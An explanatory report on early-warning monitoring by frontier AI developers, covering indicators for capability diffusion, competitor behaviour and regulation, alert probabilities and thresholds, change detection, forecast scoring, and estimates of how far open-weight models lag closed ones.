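# Early-warning monitoring of external threats by frontier AI developers

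## What early-warning monitoring is and why AI developers need it

Early-warning monitoring is the practice of deciding in advance what to watch and checking it regularly, so that an organisation learns of a disruptive change while it still has time to respond. Intelligence agencies and large companies have done this for decades. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, now have their own reasons to do it.

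A frontier developer has to decide how long to hold back a model that can find flaws in software, how much to spend on protecting its systems, and when to release. Each decision depends partly on a guess about the outside world, for instance that nobody else will offer the same ability for another year. A threat, here, is an outside change that can overturn a developer's plans or its safety assumptions. The changes most likely to do so are capability diffusion, competitors' behaviour, and regulation.

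### What a developer watches

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the frontier models that reach it first to other developers, freely available models and users. Much of the concern about it centres on open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of such a model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its publisher cannot recall it, see what people do with it, or stop them from training away its refusals. A closed model runs on servers its developer controls, so the developer can filter requests and ban accounts. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one in some dangerous skill, the closed model's safeguards protect much less, because people can get the skill from the open-weight model.

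Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a second route. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models that are cheaper to run. An outsider can also do it without permission, by sending a developer's model a very large number of questions and training on the answers. The outsider then gains part of the model's ability without repeating all the research behind it, which can erode the developer's lead.

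Competitor behaviour covers what rivals build, when they release it and how well they protect it. A developer might delay a model for three months of safety testing. If a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards in the second month, the delay improves safety less than the developer assumed. Some developers' safety policies have clauses for this case.

Regulation counts as a threat only in the narrow sense given above. A new law can forbid a planned release, change its date, or require a test that the developer has not built. Several developers have asked governments for regulation, but even a law that a developer wanted can disrupt its plans if the law comes a year early or in an unexpected form.

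### The basic terms

For example, a developer might plan its releases on the assumption that, before next summer, no open-weight model will match its best closed model at finding software flaws. The event of concern would be the appearance of an open-weight model that does so before then.

A *signal* is an observation that may carry information about an outside event. A forum rumour that some laboratory has trained an unusually strong coding model is a signal, though it appears among hundreds of irrelevant posts. An *indicator* is a signal that the developer chooses in advance and tracks because it should change before the event or at the same time. One example is the best monthly score of any open-weight model on a fixed set of hacking exercises. An *early warning* is a judgement that the event has become likely enough to prepare for, made before it happens and passed to somebody who can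 act. An example is a note in March advising the release team to plan for a matching open-weight model by June.

*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. It would be three months if the model does appear in June. A *false alarm* is a warning that no event follows. This could happen if the score rose only because somebody trained a model on the exercises themselves. The *base rate* is how often the event happens in a given period, without taking any indicator into account. If open-weight models had caught up on comparable skills twice in the past four years, the base rate would be about one event every two years.

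These quantities trade off against each other. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits the Pearl Harbor case, describes an analyst who has seen some signs of a coming attack and must either alert a decision maker now or wait for more information. Waiting uses up lead time, while alerting early raises the risk of a false alarm. Her choice depends on how she revises her prior probabilities as signals arrive, some independent and some correlated. Correlation matters for AI too, because ten news stories that repeat one leaked test result add little evidence beyond the first.

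False alarms are also harder to count than the definition suggests. If a developer is warned that somebody is about to copy its model and closes the security gap in time, no event follows, and a simple tally would count the useful warning as a false alarm. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, challenges sorting warnings into successes and failures and offers a finer typology. Any developer that scores its own monitoring needs something similar to avoid marking down warnings that helped it prevent an event.

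### Origins in intelligence and business strategy

The distinction between signals and noise entered the study of warning through the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) reconstructed the intelligence picture as officials saw it before the attack, to find out why it still surprised them. Several agencies held parts of the evidence, but nobody at the centre had put them together. Some parts were lost among signals that pointed towards a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy rules kept others from circulating.

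Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Roberta Wohlstetter and her husband Albert, quote her conclusion that the trouble was "a plethora of irrelevant" material. She also found that messages which later looked like unmistakable warnings were ambiguous in December 1941, when plenty of evidence supported the wrong readings. Choosing AI indicators by looking back at past surprises can therefore mislead. After a rival's release, it is easy to find the job advertisement or chip order that preceded it and forget similar ones that were not followed by a release.

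Collecting more data does not solve this problem, and a developer can also collect the wrong data. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book describes the danger as "a poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few threats because they are familiar. A developer that tracks its three best-known rivals in detail would be exposed to a fourth in this way.

The Wohlstetters returned to the problem in a 1979 essay with Gregory Jones on international inspection of nuclear programmes, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint. Many civilian nuclear activities also bring a country closer to a bomb, so ordinary civilian work is the noise that can hide a weapons programme. The Wohlstetters and Jones concluded that usable warning time starts, at best, when an observer can reliably tell the signal from the noise, which may be long after the first trace. In the invented case above, the hacking score rises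 in March, but analysts might need until May to rule out that somebody had trained on the test. The developer would then have one usable month instead of three. Heavy use of a model through its public service is also ambiguous, because the user can be a large customer or somebody gathering training data. The Wohlstetters and Jones added that some responses also require signals that an observer can make public without too much risk of destroying the source.

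Timely warning also requires a substantial amount of time between the detectable step and the event, and this condition is perhaps the most important one for AI. A country that already holds separated plutonium may need only days or hours to have a weapon. The United States assembled its first nuclear device, for the Trinity test, in 26 hours, including time for sleep. No inspection system can give useful notice of a step that short. Similarly, a laboratory that has finished training a model can publish the parameters very quickly. An indicator that changes only when the model is ready will be accurate but nearly useless, so a developer has to look for earlier steps.

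Business writers faced the same problem in the 1970s. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) began with companies that the oil crisis had caught unprepared. Most of them had modern forecasting and planning systems, the lack of which had been blamed for earlier corporate surprises. Ansoff compared their position to the paradox of military surprise and proposed that firms respond to weak signals, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Read and Respond to Weak Digital Signals* describes as early indicators of where and how changes are emerging. *Strategic issue management* (Ansoff, 1980) set out two systems for acting on trends and events in "real time", one for strong signals and one for weak ones, and compared both with periodic planning. Annual planning is poorly suited to AI development, where a rival's release can change the competitive situation within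 a week.

The oil-crisis firms are good evidence that owning a forecasting system does not prevent surprise, but much weaker evidence that attention to weak signals would have done so. Holopainen and Toivonen argue in *Weak signals* that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition. *What is a weak signal?* (Dufva, 2019) defines it as an indicator of a potentially emerging issue that may become significant, which is still broad enough to cover almost any odd observation about AI. Scanning for weak signals can suggest what to watch, but a developer still has to turn the suggestions into specific indicators before it can count hits and false alarms.

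Cynthia Grabo, an intelligence analyst for the US government from 1942 to 1980, gives the most practical account of how to do that. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a shortened public version of a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s, defines an *indicator* as a known or theoretical step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities. Analysts list these steps beforehand. Information that the adversary is actually taking one of them is an *indication*. Keeping expectation separate from observation stops analysts from deciding after the fact that whatever they happened to see was what they had been looking for.

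Grabo also separates strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning is a judgement that action is probable, even if it is perhaps months away. Tactical warning is notice to a commander, from radar for example, that the attackers are already moving. For an AI developer, a judgement that open-weight models will probably gain a certain skill within the year would be strategic warning, and seeing a model's download page go live would be tactical warning. Most useful responses, such as strengthening safeguards or helping software maintainers repair flaws, take long enough that a developer needs strategic warning.

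In her experience, the best warning analysis comes from reviewing weeks and months of accumulated material, including reports that looked dubious when they arrived. Following the latest news is also necessary, but it can mislead because new indications sometimes stop in the last days before an attack and analysts mistake the quiet for safety. When a rival laboratory stops publishing, the silence is similarly ambiguous. She also reports that the most nearly correct judgements in past crises often came from a minority within each agency, and that adding people tended to weaken judgements for the sake of agreement.

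Grabo thinks her method has a good record and cites analysts who correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. These are real successes, but a fair assessment would also count the warnings that no attack followed. The method also assumes an adversary who prepares. It therefore suits organised attempts to copy a model, and it suits legislation reasonably well because a bill passes through known stages. It suits capability diffusion less well because diffusion results from many separate decisions to publish, imitate and buy, which nobody plans as a whole. Monitoring diffusion is more like following an economic trend than watching an adversary prepare.

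### Watching the outside world and testing one's own models

AI companies already use the phrase "early warning", but usually about their own models rather than external threats. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. It might state, for example, that the developer must not sell a model able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon without certain protections. The developer tests its models during training and before release. In most frameworks, an early warning is a test result showing that the developer's own model is getting close to such a level, early enough to prepare the protections.

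Testing shows what a developer's own model can do under conditions the developer controls, since it has the model, picks the tasks and can repeat the run. External monitoring assesses what other people can do or are about to do, using evidence they may hide or exaggerate. A company can be excellent at testing and have little ability in monitoring. The results of both inform decisions about a model, because the risk it adds depends partly on what is already available elsewhere.

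### The Anthropic Institute's agenda

One developer, Anthropic, has publicly named early warning as a research aim, in a broader sense. Its Anthropic Institute combines three existing research teams: one that stress-tests models, one that studies how people use AI, and one that tracks AI's economic effects. At the launch, Anthropic said the Institute was also working on forecasting AI progress and had access to information that only the builders of frontier systems possess. The Institute's research agenda, published on 7 May 2026, refers to early warning in three places (Anthropic, 2026).

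The most concrete example concerns the economy. Anthropic intends to publish more detailed and frequent figures from its Economic Index, which reports on AI use and its effects on work, and to "try to be an early warning signal for significant change and disruption". A planned survey will add monthly data on how people see AI affecting their jobs. This is an actual data source, but Anthropic does not specify which figure would count as a warning or how far it would have to move.

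Early warning appears next under security, where Anthropic wants to help develop early-warning systems for new threats. It asks, among other questions, whether AI will favour attackers over defenders in cyber and biological conflict, and what kind of hotline, possibly between companies, an AI crisis would need. The last mention concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Anthropic asks how to measure the aggregate speed of AI research and development, and how related metrics might "serve as early warning signals" for recursive self-improvement. In all three places Anthropic states an aim or poses a question without giving a working method. The agenda doesn't list indicators, set thresholds, or estimate lead time or false alarms. That is normal for a research agenda, and Anthropic describes this one as open to revision.

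The agenda also differs from the monitoring described above in who would receive the warnings. Anthropic, which sees AI development from the inside, would mostly be warning governments and the public, although it expects the findings to shape its own decisions as well. Open-weight models come up in a question about who gets access to AI and its economic value. None of the agenda's questions is about how to foresee a rival's release or a coming law.

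Anthropic says that AI capabilities can advance in months, while regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators respond over years. A developer that can change a release plan in a few weeks may need only a few months of lead time. The institutions that Anthropic hopes to warn would need far more, unless they learn to respond faster, which is another of the agenda's open questions.

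## Choosing indicators and setting alarm thresholds

Most of what a developer could track about AI, from chip prices to forum gossip, would never change a decision. The developer can avoid much of this wasted effort by first listing what it would do differently after a warning, such as strengthening a safeguard, delaying a release or briefing a government. For each action, it then identifies the event that would justify the action, the steps that usually come before that event, and something it can observe at each step.

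For example, a developer might have a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws. If an open-weight model were about to match it, the developer would want to give the maintainers of widely used programs early access to its own model, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. The event to monitor for is the release of the matching open-weight model. Before then, a laboratory has to obtain enough computing power and train the model, and it will often publish weaker versions along the way. The developer can follow the computing power through company filings and test the weaker versions itself. If the repairs take four months, the developer needs an indicator that moves at least four months before the release.

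The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to secure their models against theft, but a model is exempt if a more capable model has publicly downloadable parameters. A signatory therefore needs to know how its models compare with the best open-weight ones before it decides how much to spend on guarding an older model.

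Forecasts that aren't linked to a decision tend to go unused. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) points out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance. The paper recommends conditional questions instead. A developer might ask how likely it is that an open-weight model will match its own by December if it publishes its research, and how likely if it keeps the research private.

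### Candidate indicators

A useful indicator appears much more often before the event it is meant to predict than at other times. A rival's job advertisements often fail this test. The table lists candidate indicators for capability diffusion, competitor behaviour and regulation. The lead times are rough planning assumptions, which a developer should replace with figures from its own records as these accumulate.

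| Outside change | Indicator | Where to observe it | Expected lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Best open-weight score on a private test of the skill | The developer's own tests of new open-weight models | 3–9 months if scores climb steadily | One strong release can skip the intermediate scores |
| Diffusion | Accounts that send huge numbers of wide-ranging questions | The developer's records of how people use its service | 1–6 months before a copied model appears | A large customer can look the same |
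| Diffusion | New methods that make the skill cheaper to train | Research papers and code repositories | 3–12 months | Many methods fail on larger models |
| Diffusion | Posts about using open-weight models for attacks | Public forums and known malware | Days to weeks | Misuse may already have begun |
| Competitors | Computing power and capital spending | Company filings and industry databases | 6–24 months | Capacity doesn't reveal what a rival will train |
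| Competitors | Job advertisements for testing and launch staff | Public job boards | 2–6 months | Similar advertisements appear when no release follows |
| Competitors | Unreleased models on public leaderboards | Leaderboards and software documentation | Days to weeks | The tested version may differ from the released one |
| Competitors | Changes to a rival's safety framework | Published policies | Weeks to months | A company may not follow its policy closely |
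| Regulation | A bill's progress through committees | Legislative records | 3–18 months | Many bills never become law |
| Regulation | Draft standards and consultations | Regulators' publications | 6–24 months | Important details can change late |
| Regulation | A serious AI incident followed by an official inquiry | Incident databases and news | Weeks to years | Many inquiries lead to no new rule |

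Indicators with long lead times are mostly ambiguous, and clear ones mostly arrive late, so a developer will usually want both kinds for the same event. For example, heavy spending on computing power can justify watching a rival more closely, and test scores can then confirm or weaken the suspicion. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends and capital investment as highly robust signals of AI progress, and specific timeline predictions as weak ones. Their ratings cover how consistent and independent each signal is, but not how well it predicts a date.

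Public test scores need particular care. GPT-3 scored only about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects released in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many later models have clustered in the high 80s, so the test is now of little use for ranking them. Scores can also mislead when a model has seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time. They also describe how Meta submitted to a public leaderboard a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the model it released. A developer can reduce these problems by keeping its test questions private, replacing them regularly and running the tests itself. A further problem is that a developer's releases and account bans can change the indicators it draws from its own service.

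### What researchers and regulators have proposed

The review by Sarma and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND, identifies a lack of real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains. Large language models did the primary drafting, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it, so its individual figures are worth checking against the works it cites. However, its account of the gap is consistent with Anthropic's agenda, which contains no working methods.

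Its main proposal is to measure how much AI contributes to AI research. A laboratory could record the number and length of experiments AI agents run, the share of code they write, their error rates, and the kinds of problem researchers delegate to them. Sarma and colleagues would combine these figures with data on computing power, test results and adoption in a regularly updated dashboard. They compare the result to quantitative finance, where analysts apply several statistical models to fast-moving data and use judgement to adjust the output.

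Most of these figures are private, which limits their use against external threats. A developer can measure the automation of its own research but can only guess at a rival's, and Sarma and colleagues expect such guesses to be far less reliable than internal records. They propose standard formats so that laboratories could later share results with regulators or trusted evaluators, but acknowledge that competition makes each laboratory reluctant to go first. Until laboratories share results, a developer that adopted this proposal would mainly receive warnings about its own research.

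The review also recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems automating more than 50% of AI research. This seems to conflict with its caution against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a strategic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated difficult tests, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues infer from this that meaningful thresholds are hard to specify in advance.

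The same history can also be read as showing that people explain away each threshold after a model crosses it. To allow for both possibilities, a developer can commit beforehand to holding a review within a week of an alert and to taking certain small precautions immediately, while leaving larger measures for the people at the review to decide.

A second proposal comes from *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 experts about where work on AI security would help most. One project it suggests is a set of "indicators and warning frameworks" for signs that AI-enabled hacking capabilities are under development, spreading or nearly ready for use. The paper describes the project in two sentences and doesn't list any indicators. The project is part of a wider area of work on how such capabilities affect society. The experts'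 scores ranked that area eighth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

Gekker and colleagues suggest groundwork that can help a developer choose indicators, which is to find out which missing capability currently limits attackers and trace how new capabilities changed past cyber operations. If attackers can already find flaws but struggle to turn them into working attacks, a model's score on building attacks is a better indicator than its score on finding flaws. Without this analysis, a developer could end up tracking progress on a skill that attackers already have.

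The EU code comes closest to an obligation. Under its Measure 3.1, signatories "will gather model-independent information relevant to the systemic risk", with breadth and depth appropriate to that risk. Systemic risks here are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The measure gives eight methods:

- web searches, including open-source intelligence techniques
- literature reviews
- market analyses, for example of what other available models can do
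- reviews of training data, for example for signs of tampering
- analysis of past incidents
- forecasts of general trends, such as computing power and algorithmic efficiency
- expert interviews or panels
- interviews, surveys and consultations with lay people

The list of methods begins with "such as", so a signatory may choose others. The measure sets no indicators, thresholds or frequency of checking. It is meant to inform the analysis of risks from the signatory's own model, including the design of tests for that model. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, but they don't have to estimate when a rival's model or an open-weight model will do so. The code thus gives developers a reason to monitor outside developments but doesn't require a warning system.

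The experts who led the drafting warned of a similar gap in government. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they said that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, because urgent deadlines took up its staff's time. They recommended a technical foresight unit. A developer's monitoring team could easily run out of time for scanning too if the company also expects it to handle each week's incidents.

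Published safety frameworks contain little evidence that developers have filled the gap themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, the result most relevant to monitoring external threats. Their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as biological weapons and hacking, and lacked processes for detecting emerging threats.

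Stelling and colleagues want each framework to pair a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for risk, with a level of protection that must be in place if the indicator passes its threshold. They also note that a company may need new protections when the outside threat changes, even if its own model stays the same, so an outside indicator fits this scheme as well as a test score does. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that includes these thresholds, was 17%. These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may monitor far more than its framework mentions.

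### What an alert means

In an invented example, an event has a base rate of 2% a month. An indicator raises an alert in 80% of the months that lead up to the event and in 5% of all other months. Most people who see these numbers would take an alert very seriously.

Now imagine 1,000 such months. The event follows 20 of them, and the indicator raises an alert in 16 of those 20. It also raises an alert in 49 of the 980 months that no event follows. That makes 65 alerts, of which 16 are correct, so an alert means about a 25% chance of the event:

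P(event given an alert) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.25

Alerts occur in 5% of quiet months, but about 75% of all alerts are false because quiet months are much more common than months with a threat. A month without an alert lowers the chance of a threat from 2% to about 0.4%.

The effect of a second alert is easier to see with odds. The event starts at odds of 2 to 98. An alert is 16 times as likely before an event as at other times (80% divided by 5%), so it moves the odds to 32 to 98, which is the same 25%. An alert from a second, independent indicator of equal quality multiplies the odds by 16 again, raising them to 512 to 98, or about 84%. Two indicators are independent if they don't share errors. A rise in test scores and a large purchase of chips would roughly qualify.

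If the second alert draws on the same source, as when news stories repeat one leaked test result, the chance stays near 25%. Many real cases fall in between. If a second indicator agrees with the first alert 90% of the time when the event is coming and 50% of the time when it isn't, the chance rises only to about 37%. Analysts should therefore record where each alert originated, as well as who passed it on.

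The base rate is often the least reliable number in the calculation. If an event happens about once every two years, its monthly base rate is around 4%, and the same single alert would mean a 40% chance. A developer may have only two or three past cases to work from, so it should calculate the result for several plausible base rates. If they all lead to the same decision, the uncertainty doesn't matter much.

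### When to act

Whether 25% is enough depends on what acting costs and what it saves. Let C be the cost of acting, A the loss that acting would avoid if the event happens, and p the probability of the event. A developer that acts pays C whatever happens. One that doesn't act expects to lose an additional p × A. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p × A is greater than C, or:

p > C / A

Suppose tighter safeguards cost $2 million and would avoid a $10 million loss. The developer should then adopt them if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 20%, so a single alert is enough. Delaying a release, which costs $6 million and avoids the same loss, is justified only above 60%, which would require a second independent alert. A developer can calculate these thresholds for each response before any alert arrives.

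Waiting for more evidence can raise the probability required to justify tighter safeguards. If a month's delay halves the losses they can prevent, from $10 million to $5 million, the required probability rises from 20% to 40%. The developer may then have less reason to act even if it has become more confident. The required probability also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Most of the damage from a cyberattack falls on its victims, so a developer that counts only its own losses will wait too long from the public's point of view.

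The rule is least reliable for enormous losses. If somebody claims that a $2 million precaution could avert a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the rule justifies the spending at a probability of only 0.0002%, a threshold almost any rumour would meet. Sarma and colleagues warn that such arguments can justify nearly any level of precautionary spending, partly because the costs of excessive caution are diffuse and hard to count. They favour actions that are valuable across many possible futures. This suggests using the rule for ordinary responses and choosing permanent protections against extreme events separately.

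A developer can also use the rule to choose how sensitive an alarm should be. A lower threshold on an indicator catches more events but causes more false alarms. The table compares three settings with never acting, assuming the 2% base rate and a $2 million response to every alert that avoids the whole loss when an event is real.

| Alarm setting | Events detected | Quiet months with an alert | Average monthly cost if the loss is $10 million | Average monthly cost if the loss is $200 million |
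|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0% | 0% | $200,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Strict | 60% | 1% | $124,000 | $1,644,000 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | $170,000 | $930,000 |
| Loose | 95% | 20% | $440,000 | $630,000 |

For the smaller loss, the strict alarm is best even though it misses four events in ten. The loose alarm is worse than no alarm, because the chance of an event after an alert is only 9% and the developer needs 20% to justify the expense. For the larger loss, the loose alarm is best. No single threshold suits every decision, so two teams in the same company may reasonably set different alarms on the same indicator.

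### Detecting a change in a running series

Many indicators are numbers tracked over time, such as the monthly rise in the best open-weight score. An alarm set for any unusually large monthly rise would miss a lasting but modest acceleration, in which no single month looks remarkable. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method is designed to catch such changes. Statisticians developed it in the 1950s for quality control in factories, where a machine might drift slowly out of adjustment.

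Each month, the analyst takes the new value, subtracts the usual value and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. In symbols:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the new value, m is the usual value and k is the allowance, often half the size of the change the analyst wants to detect. The alarm sounds when S rises above a threshold, h.

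Suppose that open-weight models usually gain 2 points a month on a private hacking test, and the developer wants to know if the pace doubles to 4. It sets m at 2, k at 1 and h at 4. The pace then changes in month 4:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The alarm sounds in month 7. A monthly alarm set at 6 points would never have sounded. Lowering h to 1 would have triggered the alarm in month 5, but ordinary variation would cause more false alarms.

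The method requires a stable baseline, which AI progress rarely provides. If the analyst keeps updating m with the latest months, a slow acceleration becomes part of the baseline and the alarm may never sound. Scores also rise in steps, because the best open-weight score stays flat until somebody releases a better model. Using several tests or quarterly figures partly solves this. As scores approach a test's maximum, gains shrink even if the models keep improving, so the developer has to replace the test before this happens. Sarma and colleagues ask for monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as trends. CUSUM would register a 30-point jump immediately, but the model would already be available, leaving no lead time.

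### Scoring forecasts and correcting late thresholds

A developer needs to know whether the probabilities behind its alarms are accurate. The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 25% forecast scores 0.5625 if the event happens and 0.0625 if it doesn't. Analysts average the scores over many forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

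When events are rare, an analyst can get a very low score with almost no skill. In the example with a 2% base rate, an analyst who says 0% every month will average 0.02, which looks excellent, and one who always says 2% will average 0.0196. An analyst who uses the single indicator correctly, saying 25% after an alert and 0.4% otherwise, will average about 0.016. The fair comparison is with the constant 2% forecast, which the indicator improves on by about 18%.

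The Brier score's scale can also confuse people who have to act on the results. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute adopted a rescaled version, the Brier Index, for its leaderboard of human and AI forecasters. Perfect foresight scores 100% on the index and always giving 50% odds scores 50%, while the ranking of forecasters stays the same. Good Judgment also cautions that only a fraction of the leaderboard's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Forecasters who do well on questions about the next month may do worse when the horizon is a year.

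An event that happens once every few years gives a monitoring team too few outcomes to learn from. Sarma and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts of intermediate AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. A developer could forecast the next score by an open-weight model on the developer's private test, or the date of a rival's next release. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly compares one year's forecasts from a public survey with the results.

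Forecasts still need to be scored even when the experts are well chosen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records across many topics) were about equally accurate overall.

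The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, published in 2026, cites an earlier finding that both groups underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. Forecasters in the 2026 survey disagreed widely. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, the median forecast was low, but the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to reach at least 60% by 2030.

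Underestimates of this kind lead to late alarms. Suppose a score of 80 on a private test means an open-weight model has reached the dangerous level, and the developer needs six months to prepare. If its experts expect the score to rise by 2 points a month, the developer will set the alarm at 68. If the score actually rises by 4 points a month, that alarm leaves only three months. An alarm at 56 would give six months at the faster pace and a year at the slower one. To set the alarm more cautiously, the developer can use the top quarter of the experts' forecasts instead of the median.

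Underestimating the base rate of a threat can delay an alert and also lead the developer to give it too little weight once it arrives. If the developer assumes a 2% monthly base rate when the true rate is 4%, it will put the chance of a real threat at 25% after a single alert, instead of 40%. If its threshold for responding is 30%, it will wait when it should act.

Forecasts sometimes overestimate progress, however. Sarma and colleagues note that in 2025 some prominent forecasters pushed back their dates for artificial general intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, moved his from about 2027 to about 2030. A developer that always assumed progress would beat the forecast would therefore get false alarms. It would do better to correct each threshold using its own record on that indicator. The EU code already includes the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties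 that a signatory's safety margin should account for. If past alarms on a test gave two months less notice than planned, and the score is rising by 4 points a month, the developer can lower the next threshold by 8 points.

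## Measuring how fast frontier capabilities spread

To predict when open-weight models will match its own, a developer needs an estimate of the open-weight lag, which is the time between the best closed model reaching a level of capability and the best open-weight model doing the same. Estimates published in 2026 range from about three to ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method, so a developer should know the method behind an estimate before planning around it.

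### Calculating the lag

A graph of test scores against release dates can show how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. One line follows the best closed score so far and another follows the best open-weight score so far, and each steps up when a release sets a new record. For any score the open-weight line has reached, the lag is the time between the date the closed line first reached it and the date the open-weight line did.

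The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the leading closed models, GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro was the first to pass 151.6, scoring 153.5 on 18 November 2025. In this case, the open-weight model lagged the closed models by five months.

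The same subtraction can give a different result on a different index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

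That nine-point difference is a vertical gap, the distance between the two lines on a single date. News stories often report vertical gaps, which can look small. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the benchmark LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. That gap doesn't show how much time a developer has. If closed models took six months to go from 81.1 to 83.4, the lag is six months.

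The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out. If no better open-weight model had appeared by 28 May, the best one would still have been at the level of the previous November, a lag of more than six months. An estimate made on release day therefore measures the lag at its lowest. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September.

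All of these figures give the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight model can match. A developer usually wants to know when open-weight models will match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure that until it happens. The average of past lags can be misleading because it leaves out the closed models that open-weight models haven't matched yet, and some of these may take a long time to match.

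### Epoch AI's estimate

The most widely used general estimate comes from Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, who published it on 29 May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open-weight model with the highest index score so far. They then looked for the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index on many resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

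The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, which is closer to what most people would mean by catching up. The four-month figure counts a match even if the open-weight model has the higher estimate in only 5% of resamples, when it is probably still the weaker model. That figure is therefore best read as the earliest point at which a match is plausible, which makes it safer for planning a defence.

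Edwards and Emberson also found an average vertical gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. They compare this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Someone could therefore describe the same situation as a gap of four, six or eight months without an arithmetic error.

Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind, because the newer estimate covers only five months, in which few open-weight models took the lead. A single release a few weeks earlier or later could noticeably change the average.

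The open-weight lag differs from the gap between China and the United States, although people often confuse them. They differ partly because some Chinese models are closed and American companies, Meta in particular, used to publish leading open-weight models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a gap of about six and a half months for late 2026. A developer worried about downloadable models needs the open-weight figure, whichever country the models come from.

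### Benchmark choice, training to the test and unreleased models

Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong, measured this with about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

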